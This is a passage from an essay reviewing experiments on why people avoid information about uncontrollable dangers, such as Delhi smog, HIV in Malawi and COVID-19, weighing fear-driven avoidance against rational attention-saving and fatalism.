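In Balietti and colleagues' model, effort depends on perceived control multiplied by severity. If a leaflet raises the severity people expect by 10 units, the product rises by 9 for someone whose perceived control is 0.9, by 3 for someone at 0.3, and not at all for someone at zero. Calm people who reason this way would produce the pattern in the larger reviews, where the effect of a warning shrinks as efficacy falls but doesn't change direction. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* (2026) found something similar. More frightened people complied more with preventive measures if their efficacy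 was high, but fear made no difference if it was low.

A weaker effect does not rule out emotional shutdown, however, because there may be little behaviour to reduce. If only 2% of people would take a mask after reading the mild leaflet, fear can deter at most 2%, and no experiment of ordinary size would detect that. A person who was already doing nothing about smog can also stop thinking about it without changing her behaviour.

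Opposite reactions could also cancel out, since some frightened people without a remedy might look for one while others look away. Chance explains only about 15% of the variation among the results that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, so some messages may have backfired even though the average effect was positive. A person's reaction may also change as her fear grows. Bigsby and Albarracín cite recent experiments that measured fear repeatedly in the same people and found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion. Comparisons between groups, which make up almost all the evidence in these reviews, would not reveal this pattern.

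If a frightening message backfires, fear may not be the cause. People also resist messages because they resent being told what to do, which psychologists call reactance. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies, with 10,658 participants, of language that threatens people's freedom to choose. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined earlier research and found that angrier readers were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). Messages that stressed losses produced almost the same reactance as messages that stressed gains, so people seem to resent bossy messages more than gloomy ones.

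People may also be tired of the subject. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024), which covers 24,236 people, reports a correlation of −0.25 between fatigue with health messages and the responses their designers wanted. A Delhi resident who has heard for years that the air is bad might skip the next leaflet because she is tired of leaflets, not because she is terrified or has carefully weighed whether to read it. Even so, such a familiar message is unlikely to be worth her attention.

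### Defensive reactions

The best support for emotional shutdown in these experiments comes from studies that asked about defensive reactions as well as compliance. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that strong warnings with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject or resenting the message. People in these studies may have become more defensive without protecting themselves less, which would support Witte's account of the mental process but contradict the prediction that such messages backfire.

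But both explanations fit such answers. Someone who reads that smog is deadly and masks are useless may say she would rather not think about it because she dreads it, or because the leaflet doesn't help her. To tell which, a researcher would at least need to know how frightened she was, and fear was measured in only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples. In most of those studies, researchers used the measure only to check that the message had been frightening.

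Defensive thinking can also make people more likely to follow advice. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, argue that it adds to the effect of a frightening message. In their theory, a frightened person wants to believe that the remedy works, so she may accept weak evidence for it. A worried smoker might sign up for a dubious course on quitting. If so, the defensive thinking that leads people to deny a danger they can't escape could also lead them to overrate a remedy they are offered, and researchers who measure only compliance would count that as a success.

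### Dangers without a remedy

These experiments are mostly about personal health risks that people can reduce. About four in five studies in both larger reviews concerned health, and typical advice was to get vaccinated, use a condom or stop smoking. More than half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples consisted of university students. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.24 in those, but only 0.06 in Bigsby and Albarracín's 11 comparisons on the environment. Low collective efficacy might explain the smaller figure, since one person's recycling does little for the climate, but so might many other differences between the studies.

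Experimenters also rarely try to convince people that nothing works, probably because many consider it unethical to make people feel less able to protect themselves from a real disease. When they do try to change people's sense of efficacy, they may not succeed. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022) describes an experiment that varied both threat and efficacy in articles about the pandemic. The more threatening article raised participants' sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation and did not change their intentions. The high-efficacy version made them feel slightly more capable but did not make them more confident that the precautions worked.

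People had been hearing about the virus for months by then, and one more article could hardly change their minds. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* (2021) gives a similar explanation for finding no significant link between how threatened people felt and what they intended to do. Its participants may already have felt threatened enough that a little more or less made no difference. The same problem would arise with Delhi smog, since nearly all residents have already heard that it is dangerous.

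The reviews could hardly include a danger that nobody can do anything about. Peters and colleagues and Bigsby and Albarracín count only what people do or intend to do, so a study needs some recommended action to measure. Participants in these experiments also read the warnings because a researcher presented them. At home, people who dread the subject or find it useless can stop reading after the headline. Participants who do that in an experiment may be missing from the results. Moussaoui and colleagues, for example, excluded 45 people for clicking through the Red Cross course too quickly.

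## Experiments that change how controllable or understandable a threat seems

Psychologists who study medical testing can make a threat seem uncontrollable without misleading people about a real and deadly disease. They invent a disease, or pick a mild one, and tell some participants that doctors can treat it and others that doctors can't. Everyone can then choose to learn more about their own risk.

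Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning varied how treatable people thought alopecia areata was. The condition can make people's hair fall out but doesn't otherwise threaten their health. According to HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006), the researchers told participants they were at risk, then told one group that the condition was severe and untreatable and the other that it was treatable. People who thought it was untreatable were less likely to ask for a genetic test that would settle the matter and less likely to volunteer for a future study of the disease. They also avoided looking at a brochure about it, even in private. The researchers suspected that people would avoid information about a really serious disease even more.

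The drop in requests for the test fits both explanations, because a test for an untreatable condition is both less useful and harder to bear. The brochure result helps slightly more in telling them apart. The brochure took little effort to read, and nobody was watching, so participants weren't trying to look brave or unconcerned. But someone saving her attention might also leave it unread. The refusal to volunteer is harder to explain as saving attention, since a person at risk has more reason to want research when doctors have no treatment. She might still doubt that her own participation would lead to one.

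In *Avoiding Risk Information About Breast Cancer*, Melnyk and Shepperd had women fill in a health questionnaire. Some then read a brochure about predictors of breast cancer that women can control, some read about predictors they can't control, and some read nothing. All of them could then learn their lifetime risk of the disease. The women who had read about controllable predictors declined to learn their risk less often than either of the other groups. Perhaps many women already thought of breast cancer as a matter of luck, so they learned nothing new from the brochure about uncontrollable predictors.

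Women also declined more often if they had fewer coping resources or expected to regret finding out. Someone who only wants to save attention has no obvious reason to expect regret, since she can ignore a number she can't use. This favours the emotional explanation a little, but Melnyk and Shepperd did not experimentally vary women's coping ability, and women who cope badly may differ in other ways too.

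### Calming people without giving them a remedy

Making people feel better about themselves might lead them to accept a result they refused because it threatened them, but it shouldn't if they refused it because they couldn't use it. Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd tested this in *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* (2012), and the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening* describes the procedure.

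Researchers ran three studies with about 100 students each. Each student named a trait they valued, such as honesty or compassion. Some wrote about how they had shown this trait themselves, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation, and the others wrote about a friend who had shown it. Everyone then watched a video about thioamine acetlyase (TAA) deficiency, a disease the researchers had made up, and filled in an online risk calculator. The students then said whether they wanted to see their result.

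In one study, some students heard that a pill could control the disease and others heard that no treatment worked. Among students who had written about a friend, those who heard that no treatment worked declined almost twice as often as those who heard about the pill. Students who had written about themselves rarely declined, whichever they heard.

The essay did not make the result more useful, and seeing the result was free, so students who were calmly saving their attention should have given the same answer whichever essay they wrote. The difference between the essay groups is the clearest support for emotional shutdown in any of the experiments on medical risk. However, the 100 students were split into four groups of only about 25, so "almost twice as often" may reflect the answers of only a few people.

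Another of the three studies makes it less clear that the essay worked by reducing fear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Health Screening*, some students were told that a high-risk result would legally oblige them to go to hospital for an exam, while others were told that the exam was only advisable. Among students who had written about a friend, more declined to learn their result when the exam was obligatory, but the obligation did not have this effect on students who had affirmed themselves. Avoiding a legal duty is a practical reason to decline, although the exam might be frightening too. Perhaps a student who has just described her own honesty feels she ought to face facts, even if she is as frightened as before.

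### The list of masks and purifiers

The experiment by Balietti and colleagues concerns a real danger, air pollution, and has far more participants. In India, a list of protective measures raised perceived control by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants then chose whether to see how much air pollution shortens life in their district. The researchers followed their wishes 60% of the time, so some people saw a figure they had declined. Those who saw it could earn up to 40 rupees (about 50 US cents) by recalling it after two minutes of counting coins in pictures.

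About 8% of people declined the figure with or without the list, but the list cut the share who failed to recall the figure from 27% to 20%. In the control group, people who had wanted to avoid the figure were about 20 percentage points less likely to recall it than people who had wanted to see it. People who couldn't avoid the news may therefore have protected themselves by forgetting it, but people who don't care about pollution would also both decline the figure and forget it.

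The list improved recall most among optimists, the 18% of participants who had rated their local air as very good. Their air was about as bad as that of people who had rated theirs as middling. Without the list, only 45% of the optimists recalled the figure, compared with up to 82% in more pessimistic groups. The list raised the optimists' recall by about 14 points. It raised recall in the other groups by 4 to 9 points, but those increases could be due to chance. The list also raised the share of optimists who wanted to see the figure by 6 points, as the model in the section on economic theories predicts.

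The 6-point rise in people asking for the figure is weak evidence. Balietti and colleagues (2026) compared five groups with different beliefs, and with five comparisons there is about a one-in-nine chance that luck alone will produce at least one difference this clear. Their published abstract mentions the better recall but not this rise.

If people forget a figure to protect themselves emotionally, they should misremember it as smaller than it was. The control group instead recalled a loss that was 0.16 years too large on average, and the list did not significantly change the direction of people's errors. Both results count against the emotional explanation. Optimists were more confident in their views of the local air than people with middling views, so they may have forgotten the figure because they didn't believe it.

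The list may also have helped for a reason unrelated to control. The researchers asked people to summarise it and answer a question about it, to make sure they had taken it in. The control group did nothing in its place, because the researchers thought even irrelevant text might have an effect. So the group with the list spent more time thinking about air pollution just before seeing the figure, and that alone could make the figure easier to remember.

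People who were less sure about their local air quality were less likely to ask for the figure, which does fit a fear of bad news. Someone who wants useful information should be more likely to ask when she is unsure, whereas the patient in Kőszegi's model stays away when the news could greatly change her expectations. Uncertain people may also care less about air quality.

#### The same experiment in the United States

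The researchers repeated the experiment with about 2,270 Americans. Pollution shortens their lives by about half a year on average, compared with about six years in the Indian sample. The list raised perceived control by about half a standard deviation, much more than it had in India, but it had no significant effect on how many people declined the figure (16.5% without the list and 17.7% with it) or how many failed to recall it (16.7% and 15.3%).

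Among American optimists, the list again improved recall, by about 18 points, but it did not make them more willing to see the figure. The recall result is more convincing because it appeared twice in the group where the researchers expected it. The lack of an overall effect is less surprising given how crude the measure of recall was. Losses in the American counties ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 years, and the researchers accepted any answer within half a year. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed half a year would have been marked right in any county where the loss was a year or less.

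Americans also declined the figure about twice as often as Indians, although their news was much milder. This does not match the University of Zurich's account of the research, which suggests that people avoid information more when the consequences are more serious. The Americans may have ignored the danger because little was at stake. The comparison is rough, since the Americans came from a different recruitment service and may have been in more of a hurry to finish.

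### Messages that one person makes no difference

*Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017) examined the belief that one's own actions can't affect climate change. Some participants read that individual actions, such as using less water or turning down the heating, make a difference, and others read that they have no meaningful effect. The second group saw saving energy as less of a moral matter and had weaker intentions to do it. In a further experiment, people who read that their actions had no effect reported using more energy a week later.

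The researchers concluded that the message reduced people's efforts by making energy use seem morally unimportant. This explanation is closer to a calculation about attention than to fear, though it is neither. Just as a person who can't use a warning has no reason to read it, a person who thinks her heating does no harm has no reason to feel guilty about it. Nefsky would object that she may still have a reason to contribute, as long as the outcome could fail to come about partly because too few people contribute.

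The experiment measured moral views and energy use, but not whether people kept following the subject. Someone who turned up her heating could still read about climate change every day. The experiment does show that a short text can make people feel less responsible for a shared danger, an effect that fear-appeal researchers rarely tried to produce.

### When a problem seems too complicated

People may also tune out a danger because they can't understand it. Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), propose that people who can't follow an issue feel helpless, so they depend on the government to deal with it. Depending on a government they doubt is uncomfortable, so they come to trust it. They then avoid news that might damage this trust, and remain ignorant.

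Shepherd and Kay tested parts of this chain in five studies. In Study 1, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental kinds of nuclear fusion, described in either simple words or technical jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted official agencies more to manage the technology, scoring 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for those who read the simple version. This is odd, because a harder job is usually a reason to be less confident that someone will do it well.

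In Study 2, 46 students read a simple or a complex description of a biofuel made from plants. They then rated how well pictures of two figures, labelled "public" and "government", represented the relationship between the public and the government. Students who had read the complex description rated pictures of dependence as more fitting. They also trusted the government more and were more willing to let politicians rather than scientists have the final say on energy. Students who saw more dependence tended to show more trust, as the theory implies.

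### Oil that runs out sooner

Study 3 best distinguishes the two explanations because it varied how soon a danger would arrive. Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found managing energy resources. They then told some that the United States had 240 years of oil left, and others that it had only 40 and would feel the strain much sooner. Participants rated how much they agreed that, for example, they would rather not know how bad the problem was.

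When the shortage was close, people who found the subject more complicated were more inclined to avoid it. Avoidance rose by 0.41 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived complexity. When the shortage was 240 years away, the figure was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who found the subject complicated, avoidance was also higher when the shortage was closer, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

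The emotional explanation predicts this result when a danger is worse and people feel unable to handle it. If people were tuning out to save attention, the worse danger should have had no effect or made them more interested. But Shepherd and Kay measured how complex people found energy in this study and did not vary it, so people who found energy overwhelming may also have been more anxious in general. They worded the statements to identify people who wanted to avoid the truth, which may miss people who were merely bored. Participants also only stated their preferences and never had to turn down actual information.

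### Bad news about the recession

In Study 4, 197 Americans read either a simple account of how the economy works, taken from a blog, or an account from an economics book that described the economy as a complex, nonlinear system. They also said how much the recession affected them. They then saw the titles of nine articles and rated how much they would like to read each one, believing that their ratings would help decide which article they would get. Some titles suggested good news, some suggested bad news, and some were ambiguous.

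After the simple account, people whom the recession had hit harder were more interested in the bad-news articles, but after the complex account they weren't. Among the hardest-hit people, those who had read the complex account avoided the bad-news and vague titles more than those who had read the simple one, but they didn't avoid the good news more. If they were relying on the government to manage the economy just to save effort, they should have avoided the good news too. In a separate test, people had rated the bad-news titles as the most likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy, so Shepherd and Kay argue that their participants were protecting that idea.

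But people may have wanted to skip bad news to protect their mood rather than their trust in the government. The complex account also mainly removed the extra interest that hard-hit people otherwise had, which is a weaker reaction than avoiding the subject. Among people less affected by the recession, the complex account made bad news more appealing, which neither explanation predicts.

### From confusion to helplessness

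Study 5 tested the whole chain of effects with 58 Canadians, who each read one of the same two accounts of the economy. Shepherd and Kay measured helplessness with a list of 18 things people could do to get through the recession, such as shopping at thrift stores, growing food or walking dogs for money. People who read the complex account ticked an average of 5.1 things they could do, compared with 7.2 for the others. Readers of the complex account also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more, and were more willing to ignore the economy.

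Here a lack of understanding reduced perceived control, although an account of nonlinear systems does not make it harder to walk a dog. Someone confused by smog might similarly conclude that masks are no use. If so, a plain explanation of smog could make that person feel more capable, even without advice.

Even the people who had read the complex account disagreed, on average, that they would rather not know. They scored 3.1 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, and the others scored 2.4. The study also can't establish the order of the chain, because Shepherd and Kay changed only how complex the economy seemed, and then measured helplessness, dependence, trust and avoidance one after another. Two other orders fitted the data less well, but with 58 people this is a weak test.

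The other samples are small too. In Studies 1 and 2, an effect as large as the one Shepherd and Kay found would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and several of their results were barely significant. Their theory also builds on earlier work by Kay and others suggesting that people who feel less in control put more faith in God and the government. In 2018 Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and van Elk repeated an experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and found that feeling less in control did not increase belief. This makes the larger theory less secure, although the experiment did not involve complexity or avoidance.

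Delhi residents also fit the chain badly. Shepherd and Kay expect people to look away because they trust the government, but Bose's residents stopped checking the morning reading partly because they suspected the authorities of tampering with it. Shepherd and Kay acknowledge that some people respond to a confusing problem by learning more or protesting, and mention the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street. Their theory may better describe people who start out reasonably satisfied with their government.

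### Wanting answers that are no use

Experiments by Golman and colleagues (2021), with 2,361 people in total, show that people will make an effort to get information they can't use. This contradicts the strictest form of the argument for saving attention, which holds that such information isn't worth any effort. In one experiment, participants tried to solve picture puzzles for a $2 bonus, and the last puzzle was hard. People who failed it learned that they had lost the bonus. They could then see the answer only by clicking a button repeatedly, without knowing how many clicks it would take.

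The answer could no longer earn these website workers anything, and they could have spent the time on another paid task. Yet only 7% of the 475 people who had failed the puzzle did not click, and the average was five clicks. People clicked more if the other bonus puzzles had been easy, so that failing this one had usually cost them the bonus (5.7 clicks compared with 4.3).

Curiosity faded quickly in another experiment, where people had to click five times to see an answer. Of those who could start immediately, 64% clicked all five times, compared with 38% of those who couldn't start until the next day. Interest in public dangers may fade in a similar way. People might want to know how bad the smog is on the day a school closes, but lose interest by the end of the week even if nothing has changed.

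People do not dread the answer to a picture puzzle, so the researchers also offered them feedback on how well they had done on a test. People wanted this feedback more when they expected good news, although they could not use it either way. A wish to save attention does not explain that difference. The emotional explanation fits, but a poor score on an online test is much less threatening than lung damage.

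These findings suggest that a lack of control alone is not enough to make people lose interest. When they do tune out an uncontrollable danger, something must outweigh their curiosity, which could be fear or greater curiosity about other subjects.

### Making a distant danger feel close

People may also ignore a danger because it seems remote from their lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that uses AI to help people write a story about their own lives after a future event. Participants answer questions about themselves, and the program writes the beginning of the story. They then continue it, accepting or ignoring the program's suggestions. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part, and the scenario was a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor caused by cuts to science funding. The other experiment had 894 people and used a scenario in which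 a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

Writing one's own story made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's did, by 0.36 of a standard deviation for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also increased support for acting on the danger, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

The people who knew least about these subjects were the easiest to reach, the opposite of what we would expect if people push away problems they don't understand, as Shepherd and Kay argue. For science funding, the story increased closeness by 0.55 of a standard deviation among people unfamiliar with the subject and by 0.16 among the others. Many people who wrote about satellites said they had discovered how much they depended on them, for example to pay by card. A concrete story may have made a complicated subject understandable where a technical description would have made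 it seem hopeless.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked participants how much control they felt they had over the story, and found almost no correlation with their policy views (0.04). Because the question wasn't about control over the danger, the result doesn't show that people engage with a danger regardless of whether they can affect it. These participants could also do something, since several of the questions about satellites asked whether they would vote against politicians who cut the funding.

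Participants could not easily avoid the subject, because the researchers were paying them to write about it for six or seven minutes. The researchers asked for their views immediately afterwards, so a participant whose own story frightened her into avoiding all later news of satellites would still have counted as a success.

### Scores on the four tests

The table shows which explanation each result favours on three of the four tests. It leaves out the experiments by Salomon and colleagues and by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which did not study whether people refused or forgot information. A dash means the experiment did not address the test.

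| Experiment | Who refuses free or easy information | Reaction to a more severe danger | Errors or choices that lean towards reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | Fits both | – | – |
| Melnyk and Shepperd | Fits both, slightly favours fear | – | – |
| Howell and Shepperd | Favours fear | – | – |
| Balietti and colleagues | No overall effect of control | Slightly favours saving attention | Mixed |
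| Shepherd and Kay | – | Slightly favours fear | Slightly favours fear |
| Golman and colleagues | Most people want useless answers | – | Favours fear, but not of a danger |

The two results on severity conflict, and neither study was a clean test. Balietti and colleagues did not vary severity within a country, and Shepherd and Kay did not vary complexity when they made the oil shortage more urgent. A better experiment would combine Howell and Shepperd's untreatable disease with two levels of severity and the same free risk score. If fear makes people avoid information, more of them should decline the score when the disease is more severe, and self-affirmation should remove the difference.

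None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out whether they pay attention to a threat again once there is something they can do about it. Balietti and colleagues tried to, by inviting the people who had seen the figure back two weeks later. But whether people returned was related to how they had behaved in the first session, so the researchers could not make a fair comparison. Other studies that test avoidance this way may have the same problem, because the people who most want to forget a subject are unlikely to return for more questions about it.

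## Experiments on giving up precautions when risk seems overwhelming

Fatalism means taking fewer precautions because harm seems likely anyway. Economists call it rational fatalism when it follows from a sensible calculation. A calm person who reasons this way may become less careful on hearing that a danger is greater, so rational fatalism, like reactance, can make a warning backfire without fear.

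### Why a higher risk can make a precaution less worthwhile

Suppose a woman will meet an infected person twice whatever she does, and can choose whether to go to a third meeting. If each meeting carries a 1% chance of infection, skipping the third cuts her total risk from about 3% to 2%. If each carries a 90% chance, skipping it cuts her total risk from 99.9% to 99%. She gains slightly less by skipping the third meeting in the second case, even though that meeting is 90 times as dangerous.

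| Chance of infection at each meeting | Total risk after two meetings | Total risk after three | Percentage points saved by skipping the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 8.1 |
| 33% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 14.8 |
| 60% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Suppose a person must attend n meetings and can choose whether to skip one more. If x is the chance of infection at each meeting, skipping the extra one lowers her total risk by x(1 − x)ⁿ. If she must attend two meetings and will skip a third only if that lowers her risk by at least 5 percentage points, she skips it when x is 10%, 33% or 60%, but not when it is 1% or 90%. The reduction is largest when x is about a third. With nine unavoidable meetings, it is largest when x is 10%, so people with many unavoidable exposures give up at a lower risk per exposure.

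Past exposures also give a person less reason to take precautions if she doesn't know whether they infected her. If she thinks she probably has the disease already, she has little reason to avoid catching it.

This reasoning fits incurable diseases that people either have or don't have and can't detect right away. It fits smog poorly, because lung damage comes in degrees and another bad day can add to it. A Delhi resident who decides a mask is pointless because her lungs are already ruined is treating the damage as all or nothing.

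A higher chance of infection can make a calculating person less careful, but a deadlier disease cannot. If infection becomes twice as bad, avoiding each percentage point of risk is worth twice as much, so she should be at least as careful as before. A frightened person, however, might give up precautions after hearing either kind of bad news.

### HIV in Malawi

The economist Jason Kerwin wrote on a World Bank blog that couples in Malawi used condoms for only 12% of sex acts, even though more than one in ten people there had HIV and many were very frightened of it. His paper *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (2022) tested whether some people had given up on precautions because they thought infection was inevitable.

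In 2012 Kerwin's interviewers surveyed sexually active adults in 70 villages in southern Malawi, and interviewed 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In half the villages, they ended the first survey by explaining that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 for each act.

Most people had thought the risk was far higher. In the villages that did not get the information, people on average estimated the risk at 74% for a single act with an infected partner and 91% for a year. Kerwin mentions a Malawian school textbook whose only reference to the transmission rate is the case of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. The information lowered both estimates by nearly 40 percentage points.

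People usually take more risks when they learn that something is safer, and these villagers had about 11% more sex on average. Kerwin also ranked them by their earlier estimates of the chance of catching HIV from one unprotected act with an attractive local person. Among the tenth with the highest estimates, the information reduced sex by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week. These people became more careful when they learned that the risk was lower, as rational fatalism predicts.

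If Kerwin had looked only at the average, as the reviews of frightening messages mostly do, he would have seen an ordinary response.

Two further results fit the calculation. The fall was nearly three times as large among people who had been having more sex than the median, and these people had more exposures to count. Among the most pessimistic tenth, the information also raised by 25 percentage points the share who said they had since taken an HIV test. In the villages without the information, this group had tested less than other people. People learn more from a test once they are less sure of the result.

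The rise in testing is hard to explain with Kőszegi's model, in which an anxious patient avoids the doctor when a diagnosis could greatly change her expectations. These villagers got tested more when the results became less predictable. But Kerwin relied on self-reports, and people in the same district report testing more than four times as often as official records show.

Other results fit the calculation less well. Kerwin's formula predicts that fatalism begins when a person estimates the risk of each act at 63% if she has one act to count, or 22% if she has four. It also predicts a gradual change, but in the data the change came suddenly, at estimates above 80%. Kerwin suggests that people may instead use a rule of thumb that psychologists call "exposed enough", under which a person is safe up to some number of exposures and certain to be infected beyond it.

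In the later version of the paper, people who thought they might already have HIV were not clearly more fatalistic than those who thought they did not, and the difference could easily be due to chance. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (Kerwin, 2018), an earlier version, had reported that they were more fatalistic. Kerwin concludes that people were mainly thinking of future exposures they couldn't prevent, such as a broken condom or a partner they could not refuse, but he did not ask them about such exposures.

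The main result depends on only 112 people. Kerwin chose at random which villages received the information, but not which people were pessimistic. The pessimists were older and had been sexually active for longer, and he adjusted for these differences. Nearly half of the gap came from an increase among pessimists who never received the information, from an average of 1.9 sex acts a week to 2.6. The average among those who received it fell from 1.7 to 0.9. Kerwin thinks the increase may itself be fatalism, but averages in small groups can shift for many reasons.

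Kerwin (2020), in *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information*, registered the experiment eight years after the fieldwork, so the registration doesn't show that he chose the analysis beforehand. But he had used the same measures of sex and risk beliefs in a 2012 paper on another part of southern Malawi, where the most and least worried people had the most sex. He also cites a 2015 study by Erick Gong, in which people who had thought they were probably infected had less risky sex after learning they weren't.

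But most people do not respond fatalistically. *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, which reports another experiment in Malawi, found that people lowered their estimates of AIDS deaths and used condoms less after others in their community learned their test results.

### Two infections or five

In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) found that people responded fatalistically on average. They surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and Britain in late March 2020, days after Britain's first lockdown began. Participants thought, on average, that one person with the virus would infect 28 others, while experts put the number between one and six.

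Akesson and colleagues told some participants, chosen at random, that studies showed a person with the virus infects two others, and told the rest of those who saw a message that the number was five. They randomized because worried and unworried people differ in other ways, so comparing them would not show the effect of worry. Some studies supported each figure, so neither message was false. A third group saw no message, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison because just reading about infectiousness might change people's answers.

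People who read "two" then estimated, on average, that one case would infect 21 people, and people who read "five" estimated 26. In the first group, 93% said they would probably avoid meeting people at high risk over the next week, compared with about 91% in the second. The study's best-known result comes from dividing the difference in intentions by the difference in estimates. For each extra person that participants thought a case would infect, they were about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk.

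The corresponding figure for frequent handwashing was 0.26 points, but only when people were asked about their behavior two months ahead. The messages made no clear difference to whether people would work from home.

The comparison between the two messages is sound because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. The figure of 0.5 is valid only if the messages affected people's intentions solely by changing their estimates. Each message included a picture of the virus spreading through three rounds of infection, with 8 new cases in the last round at two infections per case and 125 at five. That picture could discourage someone without changing their estimate. Many participants also did not accept the numbers, and roughly half still thought that a case would infect more than six people.

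The result also reflects only what people said they would do. Nearly everyone said they would take precautions, and the 2-point gap amounts to about 30 of 1,200 people answering differently. Promising to wash one's hands is easy, and the participants knew which answer was responsible. Akesson and colleagues estimate that lowering Americans' guesses by eight infections per case would prevent deaths worth at least $3.7 billion through handwashing alone, but this assumes that people do what they say.

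The researchers explain the result with a model like the one for HIV. Suppose a person thinks she has a 50% chance of catching the virus even if she stays at home, and an independent 50% chance of catching it from friends if she sees them. Seeing them raises her total risk by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. If she hears that the virus is more infectious and raises both estimates to 60%, seeing them adds only 24 points, so she has slightly less reason to stay at home.

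When both chances rise equally fast, as here, the model predicts the effect only in people who think they have at least a 75% chance of catching the virus if they socialise. Akesson and colleagues analysed beliefs about how infectious and deadly the virus was, not participants' beliefs about their own chances of catching it, so we can't tell how many were that pessimistic. The model also predicts an ordinary response from people who think the virus is only mildly infectious. The estimates were negative in nearly every group, whatever its members' initial beliefs, but the groups were too small to give clear results. Kerwin also points out that the study did not find the differences between people that the theory predicts.

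Participants may have been thinking about other people instead. Avoiding people at high risk mainly protects them, and may seem pointless if they will catch the virus from someone else. In a standard model of epidemics, if each case infects 26 people, reducing that number to 25 lowers the share infected at the peak by only half a percentage point. Akesson and colleagues accept this explanation is plausible too.

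Despair may also help explain why people give up precautions. For each additional person that participants believed one case would infect, the share who felt optimistic about the future fell by about one percentage point, twice the effect on avoiding people at high risk. Akesson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the message. But discouraged people may also take less care of themselves and others, and the researchers say they can't measure how much of the effect on precautions came through lost optimism.

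### Fruit, chocolate and traffic accidents

One danger can also make precautions against another seem less worthwhile. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle proposed in 2010 that people who are likely to die from causes they can't control have less reason to look after their health. Suppose a good diet will give someone an extra year of life if she reaches 75. If she has an 80% chance of reaching that age, the diet adds 0.8 of a year on average. If violence and traffic in her neighbourhood cut that chance to 50%, it adds only half a year.

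Pepper and Nettle's (2014) uncontrollable mortality risk hypothesis, unlike rational fatalism about HIV, also covers precautions unrelated to the danger. In *Out of control mortality matters*, they give the example of someone who may die in a volcanic eruption at any moment and so has little reason to eat well. Brown and Pepper (2024), in *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis*, use the idea to help explain why poorer people, who face more uncontrollable dangers, smoke more and exercise less. They describe neglecting one's health as a "contextually appropriate" response to these dangers. If they are right, safer streets would save lives directly and also encourage healthier habits.

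Pepper and Nettle tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 72 people in Britain entered their age, sex and postcode on a website and watched a loading screen that appeared to be looking up local statistics. Some then read that people like them died 13 years younger than average, perhaps because of things like traffic accidents and air pollution. The others read that people like them lived 13 years longer than average, perhaps because of diet and exercise. Everyone then chose whether to enter a prize draw for a box of fruit or a box of chocolates of equal value. Among those who had read about accidents and pollution, 31% chose fruit, compared with 57% of those who had read about diet and exercise.

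The two messages differed both in how long people lived and in whether they could control the cause, so the second experiment separated these two factors. Its 195 participants included a group who read no message about life expectancy.

| What participants read | Share choosing fruit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about life expectancy | 55% |
| People die younger or live longer, because of traffic accidents and violent crime | 51% in both cases |
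| People die younger or live longer, perhaps because of diet and exercise | 71–75% |

People's choices depended on whether they had read about controllable or uncontrollable causes of death, but not on length of life. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read about uncontrollable causes made nearly the same choices, while those who read about controllable causes chose fruit more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people give up on their health when they learn of a danger they can't control. Pepper and Nettle suggest that most people may already make choices as if their risk of death were uncontrollable.

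The messages about controllable causes also mentioned diet just before people chose between fruit and chocolate, which could have made fruit more attractive without changing how much control people felt they had. Pepper and Nettle ruled out a different explanation, that people were copying their healthy neighbours, because fruit was just as popular when people read that bad habits caused early deaths.

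In the third experiment, 237 people at a stand in a shopping centre in north-east England filled in a card for a prize draw. They read that local people were living longer and were asked why. Some cards offered answers about accidents and crime, and others offered answers about people taking better care of themselves and having more control over their healthcare. Among people whose cards mentioned accidents and crime, 22% chose fruit over chocolate, compared with 34% of the others (p = 0.054, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The experiment took place in November, and some shoppers chose chocolate as a Christmas present.

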